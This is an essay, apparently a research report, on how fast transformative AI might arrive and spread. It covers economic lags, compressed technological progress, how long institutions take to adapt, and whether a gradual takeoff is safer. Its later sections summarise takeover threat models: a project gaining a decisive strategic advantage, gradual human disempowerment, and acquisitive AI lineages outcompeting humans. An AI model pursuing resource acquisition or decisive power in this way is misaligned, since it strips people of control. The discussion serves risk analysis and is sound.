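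Many forecasters also expect AI's abilities to arrive late. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. To count, AI had to do better on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

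These dates are decades later than those of the AI Futures forecasters, but AI's recent progress compared with forecasts is a reason to doubt them. The panel's experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for one model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025.

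Errors like these are stronger evidence against forecasts of slow AI progress than against forecasts of slow economic growth. So far, little evidence contradicts economists' expectation that AI will have modest effects on total output. But if AI soon reaches abilities that forecasters expected in 2050, the economy will start adjusting much earlier than they assumed, even if it adjusts slowly.

### How AI could shorten the lags

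AI may be able to help with its own adoption, whereas electricity could not redesign the factories that used it. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* argues that AI could become the first technology more adaptable than people. Training a skilled worker takes years, but once an AI has learned a job, a company can copy it in seconds and give it a different job the next day. Much of what slows adoption is cognitive work that AI might help with, such as rewriting old software, redesigning procedures and preparing documents for regulators. If established firms adopt AI too slowly, new ones could use it for most of their work from the start.

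This reply is strongest where the delay consists of work that AI can do. It is weaker where people are waiting for a court ruling, the end of a contract or a reason to trust the system. In the data that Demirer and colleagues collected, human review absorbed most of the gain even in software, which should be one of the easiest industries for AI to reorganise.

Weak links may also be less severe than Jones assumes. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which economic growth exceeds 30 percent a year once AI does only about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Stronger bottlenecks usually delayed this acceleration but did not prevent it. Growth takes off within the simulation's first five years, which Epoch AI considers far too soon to be plausible.

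Part of the difference comes from the elasticity of substitution. Epoch AI's default setting corresponds to about 0.6, while Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25. If half of all tasks became free and workers moved to the rest, output would rise nearly sixfold at 0.6 and 2.5-fold at 0.25. But the lower estimate is for the stages of making software, and the whole economy could be more flexible. Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI that can do most cognitive work, because no economy has had such AI.

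Physical work is the largest remaining weak link, and robots could help with it. Second Thoughts describes a hypothetical project that lands ten thousand robots on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, where they mine, manufacture and double their number every year. They need no permits, and nobody lives nearby to object. After ten years there are ten million robots. Their doubling time then falls to six months, and ten years later there are ten trillion.

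Even in this scenario, exponential growth from a small base takes time. Ten thousand robots would take about 17 years to become a billion if their number doubled every year, and 8 or 9 years if it doubled every six months. Self-replicating robots could therefore shorten an impact takeoff from half a century to a decade or two, but probably not to a year or two unless they doubled much faster or started from a far larger number. Second Thoughts makes its argument about the long run and calls predictions of massive change within a few years unrealistic.

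### What a slow economy would and would not delay

A soft impact takeoff would delay whatever needs many people, firms or factories to change together. Total output and the construction of houses and power stations would rise late. New medicines would still have to go through trials. Weapons needed in large numbers would also arrive slowly, which would limit how quickly a lead in AI could become a lead in military strength.

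Job losses could come sooner than the averages suggest, and could be serious in a few professions while a country's overall growth still looks ordinary. Jones expects pay to rise in occupations where AI takes over most tasks but people remain essential, as with radiologists, and to fall where AI takes over everything, as could happen to Uber drivers. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by about 4 percent by 2030 even as wages rise in other occupations. In its extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth, and 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

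AI can speed up AI research with hardly any adoption in the wider economy, because this feedback loop requires only that a few AI companies use their own models. Slow adoption elsewhere could reduce the revenue that pays for chips, but it would not otherwise slow the takeoff in AI capabilities.

Some of the most dangerous uses of AI do not need broad adoption. Jones argues that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed up the harm, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory would not have to wait for banks and hospitals to adopt it. A government could likewise use a small number of systems to plan military operations, monitor its opponents or influence an election. Kokotajlo's scenario, in which a very expensive AI gains decisive influence over a government while economic growth is still normal,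 is another example.

Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but concludes that their best arguments concern the speed and scale of the change rather than its direction, and that none is decisive. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and recommends using the intervening years to prepare.

Some of that preparation would also spread slowly. An attacker may need only one capable AI and one unpatched system, while defenders have to fix software in thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities, many of which are slow to adopt new technology. If AI improves quickly while the economy adapts slowly, these organizations could remain exposed for years.

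## Whether ten or twenty years is short

Whether a takeoff of ten or twenty years is short depends on how much changes during it and how long people take to adapt to those changes. For example, ten years is enough for a hospital to replace its vulnerable software if the attacks on it stay much the same, but not if attackers invent new methods every few months.

### A century of progress in a decade

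The best-known estimate of the amount of change comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper for Forethought. They think AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow AI development. The ten years would start soon after AI as a whole does as much research as all human researchers together, or possibly a few years later. In early 2025 they expected AI to do that much research within two decades.

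Their argument starts from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because the same chips could run ten times as many AI systems of a given ability each year, and the stock of chips available to run them grew 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI's share is small, but that share soon becomes large. If AI does a thousandth as much research as people do, at this rate it does 2.5 percent as much a year later, about 60 percent after two years and nearly 16 times as much after three.

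The comparison somewhat favors AI because it counts improvements in AI software but not in the tools that human researchers use. The growth rates also depend on one another, because companies would buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving. But the argument can hold even if growth is much slower. In Forethought's conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and research effort grows only fivefold a year.

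More effort does not produce proportionally more progress. Let *R* be total research effort and *T* the level of technology, measured by how much people can produce with a given amount of labour and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of *T* = *k* × *R* to the power 0.75 ÷ *T* to the power 2.4

The constant *k* sets the starting speed. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent 2.4 reflects how much harder ideas became to find between 1930 and 2015. With these values, if research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 1.25 percent a year, which raises *T* about 3.5-fold over a century.

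To fit a century of progress into ten years, technology has to advance ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump about 21-fold to reach that speed, then grow by 40 percent a year to maintain it as ideas get harder to find. In total, effort rises about 620-fold over the decade. In the conservative scenario, it rises ten million-fold, which by the same formula would bring more than 300 years of progress.

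### The discount for laboratories

The calculation so far covers only the thinking in research. Research also needs equipment, people or robots to operate it, and experiments that take time, such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give thinking a weight of 70 percent, roughly labour's share of research spending, and physical work and equipment a weight of 30 percent. If the physical side does not grow at all, thinking has to increase about 9,800-fold instead of 620-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario.

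This discount is small because, in the formula, enough thinking can always make up for missing laboratories. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1, whereas Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for the stages of making software. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same weights, unlimited thinking could multiply effective research effort by at most 3.3 while laboratory capacity stayed fixed. Technology would then advance at most two and a half times as fast as before. A century of progress in a decade would require nearly 190 times as much laboratory capacity by the end of the decade.

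Robots could build some of the additional laboratories. In an example from Forethought, automated factories build more automated factories, doubling their number about every two and a half years. If laboratories multiplied at that rate, a 190-fold increase would take about 19 years. With this lower elasticity, a century of progress would therefore take closer to two decades than one, even with robots building the laboratories.

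In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable formula, suggested by Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Under this formula, ten million times as much effort makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast. If effort grows at a steady rate, the decade brings roughly 70 years of progress. The formula also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case for a full century of progress is no longer clear on these assumptions.

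They still think a century is more likely than not. One reason is that fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for a standstill in particle physics. With so much thinking available, researchers could also design each experiment far better, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), however, slow innovation in one sector can hold back every sector that depends on it. The paper also says that new ideas in computer chips, farming and cancer research are getting harder to find. Forethought's formula already accounts for that difficulty but not for the dependence between sectors, so the dependence is the more serious objection. For example, a century of progress in mathematics would change daily life little if nobody could build anything with it.

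A tenfold pace is therefore better treated as the fast end of a plausible range. If laboratories remain a bottleneck, technology might advance five times as fast as it has, or only two or three times as fast. At five times the past pace, a century of progress would take twenty years.

### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold pace by compressing the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent countries write constitutions within a year, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

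People would not notice a tenfold speedup in technology if they also thought, argued and voted ten times as fast, but technology could speed up without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

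The Industrial Revolution was a slower transition. Historians usually date it in Britain from about 1760 to 1840. British output grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year, slow by modern standards, and slightly more than tripled over those eighty years. Even at that rate, the country's institutions fell far behind. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, but Parliament did not appoint factory inspectors until 1833. Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade, did not gain its own members of Parliament until 1832. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 37 percent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated.

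Output would have to rise by almost 13 percent a year to grow as much in ten years as it did during the Industrial Revolution. Over twenty years, it would need to rise by 6 percent a year, not far above the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. So at their rate, a twenty-year takeoff could produce most of that growth in a quarter of the time, though they think explosive growth very unlikely.

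Fast growth does not always overwhelm a society, however. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978. Hundreds of millions of people moved to cities or changed occupation, and the state remained in control. But China was largely adopting technologies that richer countries already used, so its officials could study how factories, cars and stock markets had changed those countries, while officials facing an AI takeoff would have no earlier example to study.

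### How long adaptation has taken

The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945, and its plan for international control of nuclear energy failed the following year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, opened for signature in July 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. By then five countries had tested such weapons, and the United States alone had about 30,000 warheads. If weapons technology had advanced ten times as fast, it would have made 230 years' worth of progress in those 23 years.

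Legislation can be faster, but the technology may change before the law takes effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, due to apply two years later. In July 2026 an amendment postponed those duties, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The duties will now apply to some systems from December 2027 and to others from August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. If the trend METR measured continues, the length of task that AI can complete will grow about 22-fold during the shorter postponement, which is 16 months.

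Replacing the world's encryption is taking longer still. Much of what protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* records how the US standards agency chose replacements. The agency issued a formal call for proposals in December 2016 and accepted 69 candidates a year later. It narrowed these to 26 by January 2019, then to seven finalists and eight alternates in July 2020. It published the first three standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after the call.

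Equipment still has to be updated after a standard is published. NIST planned to remove the vulnerable methods from its standards by 2035, although it wanted high-risk systems to switch much earlier. By then, the entire process would have taken about nineteen years.

An adversary can copy encrypted messages today and read them once it can break the encryption, so there is less time to prepare than there seems to be. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives this as one reason for acting before large quantum computers are available. The cryptographer Michele Mosca adds the number of years a secret must be kept to the number of years it will take to switch to new encryption. If the total exceeds the time until someone can break the current encryption, it is already too late. A hospital that must keep medical records private for twenty years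 and takes eight years to switch needs 28 years of warning.

Workers adapt slowly too. Imports from China rose steeply after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American towns that made furniture, clothing or toys lost jobs. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the shock levelled off around 2010, but the employment rate in the hardest-hit places was still depressed in 2019. In later research with two colleagues, they found that the number of jobs in these places had recovered, but mainly because people who were too young to work when the shock hit had found jobs outside manufacturing.

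Schooling takes a fairly fixed number of years, so a child who starts at five in 2027 will leave at eighteen in 2040, three years after the end of a ten-year takeoff that also began in 2027. If careers last about forty years, then twenty years after a change to schooling takes effect, only around half the workforce will have started work since the change. Adults can learn new skills, and many will have to, but the people who run governments and companies in a crisis rely heavily on what they already know. Forethought notes that background knowledge is hard to catch up on once decisions are arriving quickly. Replacing the decision-makers also takes time, and a ten-year takeoff contains only two or three American presidential elections.

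These examples are difficult adaptations, chosen partly because they were slow, so they do not show how long adaptation takes on average. Governments have sometimes moved much faster.

### Why some responses were fast

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in September 1987, only 28 months later. Rich countries had largely stopped producing CFCs by 1996.

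The agreement came quickly because the problem was unusually manageable. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. Governments had set up a framework for negotiations in the Vienna Convention two months before the report of the hole. They also wrote the protocol so that they could tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty, and they tightened them in 1990. An agreement on AI could include a similar provision. It would lack the advantage of having few producers if many countries and companies could train dangerous models, though today only a few can build the most powerful ones.

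Even in this case, diplomats could not make the ozone layer recover quickly. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists do not expect the layer over Antarctica to recover fully until the 2060s.

Covid vaccines arrived faster still. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December. Vaccines had usually taken years to develop. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally ran in sequence, and the virus was spreading so widely that trials soon had enough infections to compare.

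But most of the preparation happened before those eleven months. Researchers had first used messenger RNA, the molecule this vaccine is based on, to make proteins in living mice in 1990. After earlier outbreaks of related coronaviruses, others had worked out which part of the virus a vaccine should target. If the pandemic had come in 1995, no amount of money could have completed the remaining decades of research in time.

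Official schedules caused delays even at the height of the emergency. American regulators held the key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Forethought suggests this may have been because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Distributing the vaccines took much longer than inventing them, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

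### What urgency can shorten

One objection is that the slow adaptations may have taken so long because nobody was in a hurry, and that a takeoff would make them urgent. Governments can agree a treaty in 28 months and authorise a vaccine in eleven, but diplomats negotiating in peacetime have other priorities, and a company has little reason to replace encryption that still works.

Nuclear diplomacy gives the objection some support. Within ten months of the end of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a direct communications link between their leaders and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had come close to nuclear war first. Waiting for urgency works only if people survive the first emergency and can learn from it.

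The switch to post-quantum encryption is the best current test of how much urgency can speed up a transition. In June 2026 a presidential order brought forward the deadlines for the US government's most important systems. Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031* gives the new deadlines as the end of 2030 for the methods that set up secret keys and the end of 2031 for digital signatures, four or five years earlier than the final date in the previous plan.

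AI then made the problem more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards. Even so, both companies moved their own switch to those standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. If they meet that date, the earlier schedule was much longer than it had to be.

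Both companies could hurry only because NIST had finished its standards two years earlier. If someone had found the same weaknesses in early 2019, cryptographers would have had 26 candidates and no agreement on which to trust. Choosing quickly would have been dangerous, because they come to trust a candidate through years of failed attempts to break it. In 2022, an attack that took a weekend on a laptop broke the signature scheme Rainbow, one of the seven finalists named in 2020.

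Other steps are hard to speed up even now that the standards exist. On 2 December, before the companies' announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the agency's list of actions would take months to years to complete. Operators must find every place where they use the old methods, and they cannot issue new digital certificates until they have set up the authorities that vouch for those certificates. In September only 16 implementations of the new standards had the certification that federal buyers need. The institute welcomes the urgency but warns that trying to finish the switch immediately, rather than just start it, would cause outages.

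Hardware can make the deadline earlier than it seems. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An organisation that buys such a machine in 2026 and expects to use it for fifteen years may have to replace it early or leave it exposed, when better planning before the purchase would have cost little.

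So urgency can remove much of the waiting, but it saves less time on work that has to happen in sequence or that depends on equipment already in place. It also has to come early enough, because in a takeoff that accelerates like the fifteen-year example, the years with the most room for preparation look the most ordinary. Faster progress doesn't necessarily create urgency. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in the same year that AI's measured progress sped up.

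### Whether AI could speed up adaptation

People in a takeoff would also have AI to help them, which nobody had in 1945. Besides rewriting old software, AI could check draft regulations for conflicts with existing laws and tutor every displaced worker individually. It could also shorten the testing that took up so much of NIST's eight years. If models can find weaknesses that cryptographers have missed for decades, a standards agency could run thousands of them on each new candidate algorithm and rule out the weakest within weeks.

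AI can help less where people have to agree. A government may suspect that a treaty drafted by the other side's AI contains hidden advantages for that side, and legislators still have to persuade voters. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would necessarily make negotiations over new institutions or treaties dramatically faster. Decisions will also be slow if officials take years to trust an AI adviser's judgement, however quickly it gives advice.

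Baumann raised the possibility that social and political change keeps pace with economic growth. Parliaments and courts would then speed up too. The Industrial Revolution is a reason to doubt this, since about sixty years passed between Arkwright's mill and the first factory inspectors.

AI also helps the people causing the problem. The same ability that helps a standards agency test candidate encryption methods faster also helps an attacker search for weaknesses in the encryption people use now. Defenders gain time only if they get the capable model first and can act on what it finds. Anthropic and OpenAI say this is why they test models for this ability before release.

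### If growth stays slow

The claim that ten or twenty years is short is weakest if AI changes the economy as gradually as many economists expect. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, American growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Twenty years at that rate would produce as much growth as 25 years at the usual 2 percent. Existing institutions can handle that, and a country that failed to prepare could correct most of its mistakes as it went along.

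Adapting would be harder if growth were 4.7 percent a year, which is within Moll and Imas's baseline. Twenty years would then bring as much growth as 46 ordinary years, about what the United States had between 1980 and 2026. Americans adapted to that much change, including the internet and the loss of much of their manufacturing, but they had more than twice as long. A new generation would have time to leave school, but many people in mid-career would have to change occupation more than once.

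But slow economic growth would not delay every danger. The encryption weaknesses came to light in a year when forecasters still expected growth of about 2.5 percent. Even in a slow economy, twenty years may give schools and labour markets ample time to adapt, but weaknesses in their software may need fixing sooner.

### Where the premise holds

A simple calculation can separate these cases. It starts with a problem that would arrive in fifty years at the present pace of change, and sooner if change were faster. The table compares the time until the problem arrives, assuming people start preparing today, with the time the adaptations described above took, or will take on current plans. The calculation treats economic growth and technological progress as interchangeable, which is only roughly right.

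| Pace of change | The problem arrives in | Ready in time | Not ready in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times (growth of 2.5 percent) | 40 years | All of them | None |
| 2.3 times (growth of 4.7 percent) | 22 years | AI Act, schooling, full encryption switch | Nuclear treaty, by about a year |
| 5 times (a century in twenty years) | 10 years | AI Act, encryption standards | Schooling, full encryption switch, nuclear treaty |
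| 10 times (a century in ten years) | 5 years | Vaccine with the research already done, Montreal Protocol after the ozone hole | All the others |

The result depends on the choice of fifty years. If the problem were nearer, every preparation would move towards the last column. The result also assumes a constant pace, which makes it too favourable for problems that arrive late in an accelerating takeoff.

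At two to three times the present pace, twenty years is short only for the slowest adaptations, such as agreements between rival powers and the recovery of towns that have lost their main industry. At five times, it is also short for anything that depends on a new generation or on replacing equipment everywhere. At ten times, it is short for ordinary legislation as well, unless lawmakers work much faster than they did on the AI Act. Twenty years is not short at any of these speeds for problems that a few organisations can solve with tools they already have.

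Urgency and AI would shorten some of these times, perhaps by half or more where the work is mostly software, but starting late could use up the time saved. If a government waited five years to see what happened, it would still have 17 years to prepare at 2.3 times the present pace, enough to put a generation through school, but it would have no time left at ten times the present pace.

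## Whether a gradual takeoff is a safer one

A government that starts late might still do well if each step of the takeoff were small enough to correct. Many people who expect a soft takeoff rely on this, with good reason.

### The case that it helps

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post, presents the strongest version its writers could find of a view held by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If a company releases a somewhat more capable model every year, a safeguard that works on one model will probably almost work on the next. The company can then find the gaps in, for example, a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons while those gaps are small. After a sudden jump in ability, the same filter might fail completely.

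Researchers can also use each model to help make the next one safe. The post gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6, which means getting GPT-6 to do what people intend. This works only if checking safety research is much easier than doing it, and if a model can help with that research while still too weak to be dangerous. A commenter doubted that people could judge the work of an AI smarter than themselves. METR's 2026 tests give that doubt some support, since models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check, as it often is in safety research.

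People outside the companies would also benefit from a gradual takeoff. Legislators usually respond to technologies they have already seen, and rival companies may agree to slow down once a test reveals a dangerous ability.

The post also argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. There would be less spare computing power for a company to put into a new method, and the few companies at the front would find it easier to coordinate than a larger group would later. It could then be worth giving up some time before the takeoff to gain time during it. Another commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company that hurries may only make a fast takeoff happen sooner. Later forecasts favour the objection, since by November 2026 forecasters expected AGI sooner but many also expected a shorter takeoff.

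Some of these benefits require only that AI improves without jumps, while others require the takeoff to last years. If AI improved smoothly but the takeoff lasted ten months, developers could still adjust their filters, but legislatures would hardly have time to act.

Small steps can also add up to a large risk. If a company builds twenty generations of AI and each has a 2 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 33 percent. A gradual takeoff reduces the danger only if people learn enough from each generation to make the next one safer and can try again after most failures.

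### Whether a small lead could become decisive

If a single country, company or AI became strong enough to overrule everyone else, there might be no second chance. Bostrom called a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect a soft takeoff often think such a lead is unlikely, because several great powers advanced together during the Industrial Revolution and kept one another in check.

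Kokotajlo accepted in 2019 that AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would be able to take over the world. The argument starts from the military advantage that a thirty-year technological lead used to give. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A modern fighter pilot facing planes thirty years older would be limited only by ammunition. Small but technologically advanced countries repeatedly defeated much larger empires. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the whole world. This is the weakest example, because Germany's army would have lost the trade and supplies it depended on.

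If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as thirty years was then. Technology companies often have leads of that length. The leader could use everything others published as well as its own secrets, so it would not have to discover more than the rest of the world combined. Rivals would still have to steal those secrets at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own.

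One objection is that a leader in AI would lose its advantage as rivals trade, copy and catch up. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. A country that refuses to sell its inventions also loses income, and other countries can unite against it. Kokotajlo replied that one company can keep secrets much better than a whole economy can, and that investors or a government could support it for years without sales.

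Kokotajlo later found a more serious flaw. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) says the original argument was wrong because it confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose each project gains 50 ideas a year, the leader is 100 ideas, or two years, ahead, and a decisive lead is thirty years, or 1,500 ideas. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-year lead is enough, but three years of progress is still 1,500 ideas, and the leader's 100 ideas now amount to a lead of only about ten weeks.

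The leader can widen the gap if it relies mainly on its own secret discoveries. If every project did so, a leader that started two years ahead would speed up first and stay two years ahead, just as two identical cars that join a motorway two seconds apart stay two seconds apart while the distance between them grows as they accelerate. But if 90 percent of new ideas are public, all the projects speed up together and most of the two-year lead disappears.

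A decisive lead therefore requires secrecy or an unusual concentration of research. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff would probably have enough for such a lead. It might also gain control of a government through lobbying and other means, without fighting a war. Christiano thought it plausible that a major country, though not a company, could get far enough ahead to win a war easily. Anthropic's redactions to METR's 2026 assessment were some sign of the secrecy Kokotajlo had predicted.

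A country might also gain overwhelming power without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could do so through economic growth alone. If growth keeps accelerating, a country that stays a fixed time ahead of another pulls further ahead in output. If two equal countries both follow the fifteen-year path described earlier, but one starts a year later, the leader's economy is about 3 percent larger after its first year and nearly 90 percent larger after its fifteenth.

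This calculation assumes that the second country learns nothing from the first. In an online discussion, one participant argued that stopping the spread of technology would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replied that ideas would still spread at an ordinary human pace even when the leader is advancing 100 times as fast as usual. If that is right, faster progress makes it easier for the leader to stay ahead, and a soft takeoff keeps power balanced only if rivals can also copy the leader's ideas faster.

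### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people. People have some influence through their work, as well as through voting and shopping. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator cannot ignore the population entirely.

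AI could remove the need for people one job at a time. A firm that has people make its decisions loses business to a firm that lets AI make them faster and better. As wages disappear, people have less to spend, so firms have less reason to produce what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces may not need their cooperation.

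Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying for rules that let them replace more. If the state taxes those companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. People might end up comfortable but powerless, or unable to compete with AI for land and energy.

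All of this could happen without a jump in ability or an AI that disobeys its instructions, and it could look like good news for years. In a simplified projection from the paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before AI can do every task.

Davidson gives the best reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson argues that people would still own the companies and machines, so income would go to human owners even if nobody earned a wage, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. Davidson agrees that most people might lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would. The few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would have strong reason to stop before they lost control themselves. Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of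 power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as all humans ending up powerless when AI reliably does what people intend.

Davidson adds that a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them. But they also need enough power to act on what they learn. Owning property only partly protects them, since it depends on a state willing to enforce their rights. Someone who loses their savings today can still get a job, but couldn't in an economy that needs no workers. And if Davidson is right that a small elite would keep control, a gradual takeoff could be a disaster for everyone else.

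Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one describe many ways in which the harm reinforces itself but none in which it provokes resistance that slows it. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps long before AI can do it. Workers who still have bargaining power might use it to win lasting protections. Such resistance makes the slide less certain, but it doesn't make the transition safe, because it could also lead to serious conflict.

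### Competition among fairly friendly AIs

In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raymond Arnold (2025) starts from much more favourable assumptions. Arnold supposes that superintelligent AI is somewhat kind, that experiments on weaker systems give useful information about stronger ones, that defensive technology contains AIs that try to improve themselves explosively, and that Earth begins as a protected zone. In the scenario, however, nobody has fully solved alignment, and no single authority governs all the AIs. Arnold considers these assumptions very unrealistic, but adopts them to answer people who expect to get through a soft takeoff without permanent safeguards.

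Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and some lineages will try to acquire as much as they can. This matters little while the solar system has plenty of unused resources. Once those run out, the most acquisitive lineages have the most resources and descendants, and any lineage that gives up resources to protect slower, weaker humans is at a disadvantage. Arnold guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 very unrealistic.

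A small difference in growth rates could be enough for one lineage to catch up with all the others combined. Suppose it starts with a millionth of their resources. If its resources double every year while theirs double every two years, it catches up in about 40 years.

The AIs might see this coming and agree to prevent it. Arnold accepts that such an agreement would solve the problem, but only if the AIs made it while those that still cared about people were strong enough to enforce it. They would think so fast that a one-year delay could allow as much change as hundreds or thousands of years of human history.

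In the comments, a reader who favours "muddling through" asks what someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have done to make the future go well. The reader argues that this person might have foreseen trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet, and that any detailed plan would have failed or made things worse. The reader also fears that a power strong enough to prevent Arnold's outcome would become a permanent dictatorship, and prefers to deal with the dangers already visible.

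Arnold agrees that nobody can plan the whole transition and that people might find the safeguards they need by muddling through. But someone in 1712 could at least have recognised that everything was about to change, and people now can rule out plans that depend on competing AIs staying kind when nothing keeps them that way.

This argument is the most speculative of the three, and Arnold admits to being very uncertain about it. It also assumes that defence eventually fails. Another reader pointed out that if people could defend one region of space perfectly, they would lose the rest of the universe but survive. Still, a smooth takeoff doesn't by itself solve the underlying problem, because decades of peaceful coexistence with AI would not show that the peace could last once resources became scarce.

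### Why small accidents may fail to warn

People might avoid all of these outcomes if smaller accidents alerted them in time. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that favours halting the development of more capable AI, such an accident would have to come early enough, and be sudden and shocking enough for people to notice. People would also have to blame AI for it, and respond by restraining AI rather than by building more.

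A pandemic that someone created with AI's help would be shocking, but investigators might never discover that AI had played a part. They still disagree about where Covid came from. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. The pandemic could occupy them for years without slowing AI companies much, leaving them little or no time to act on the warning.

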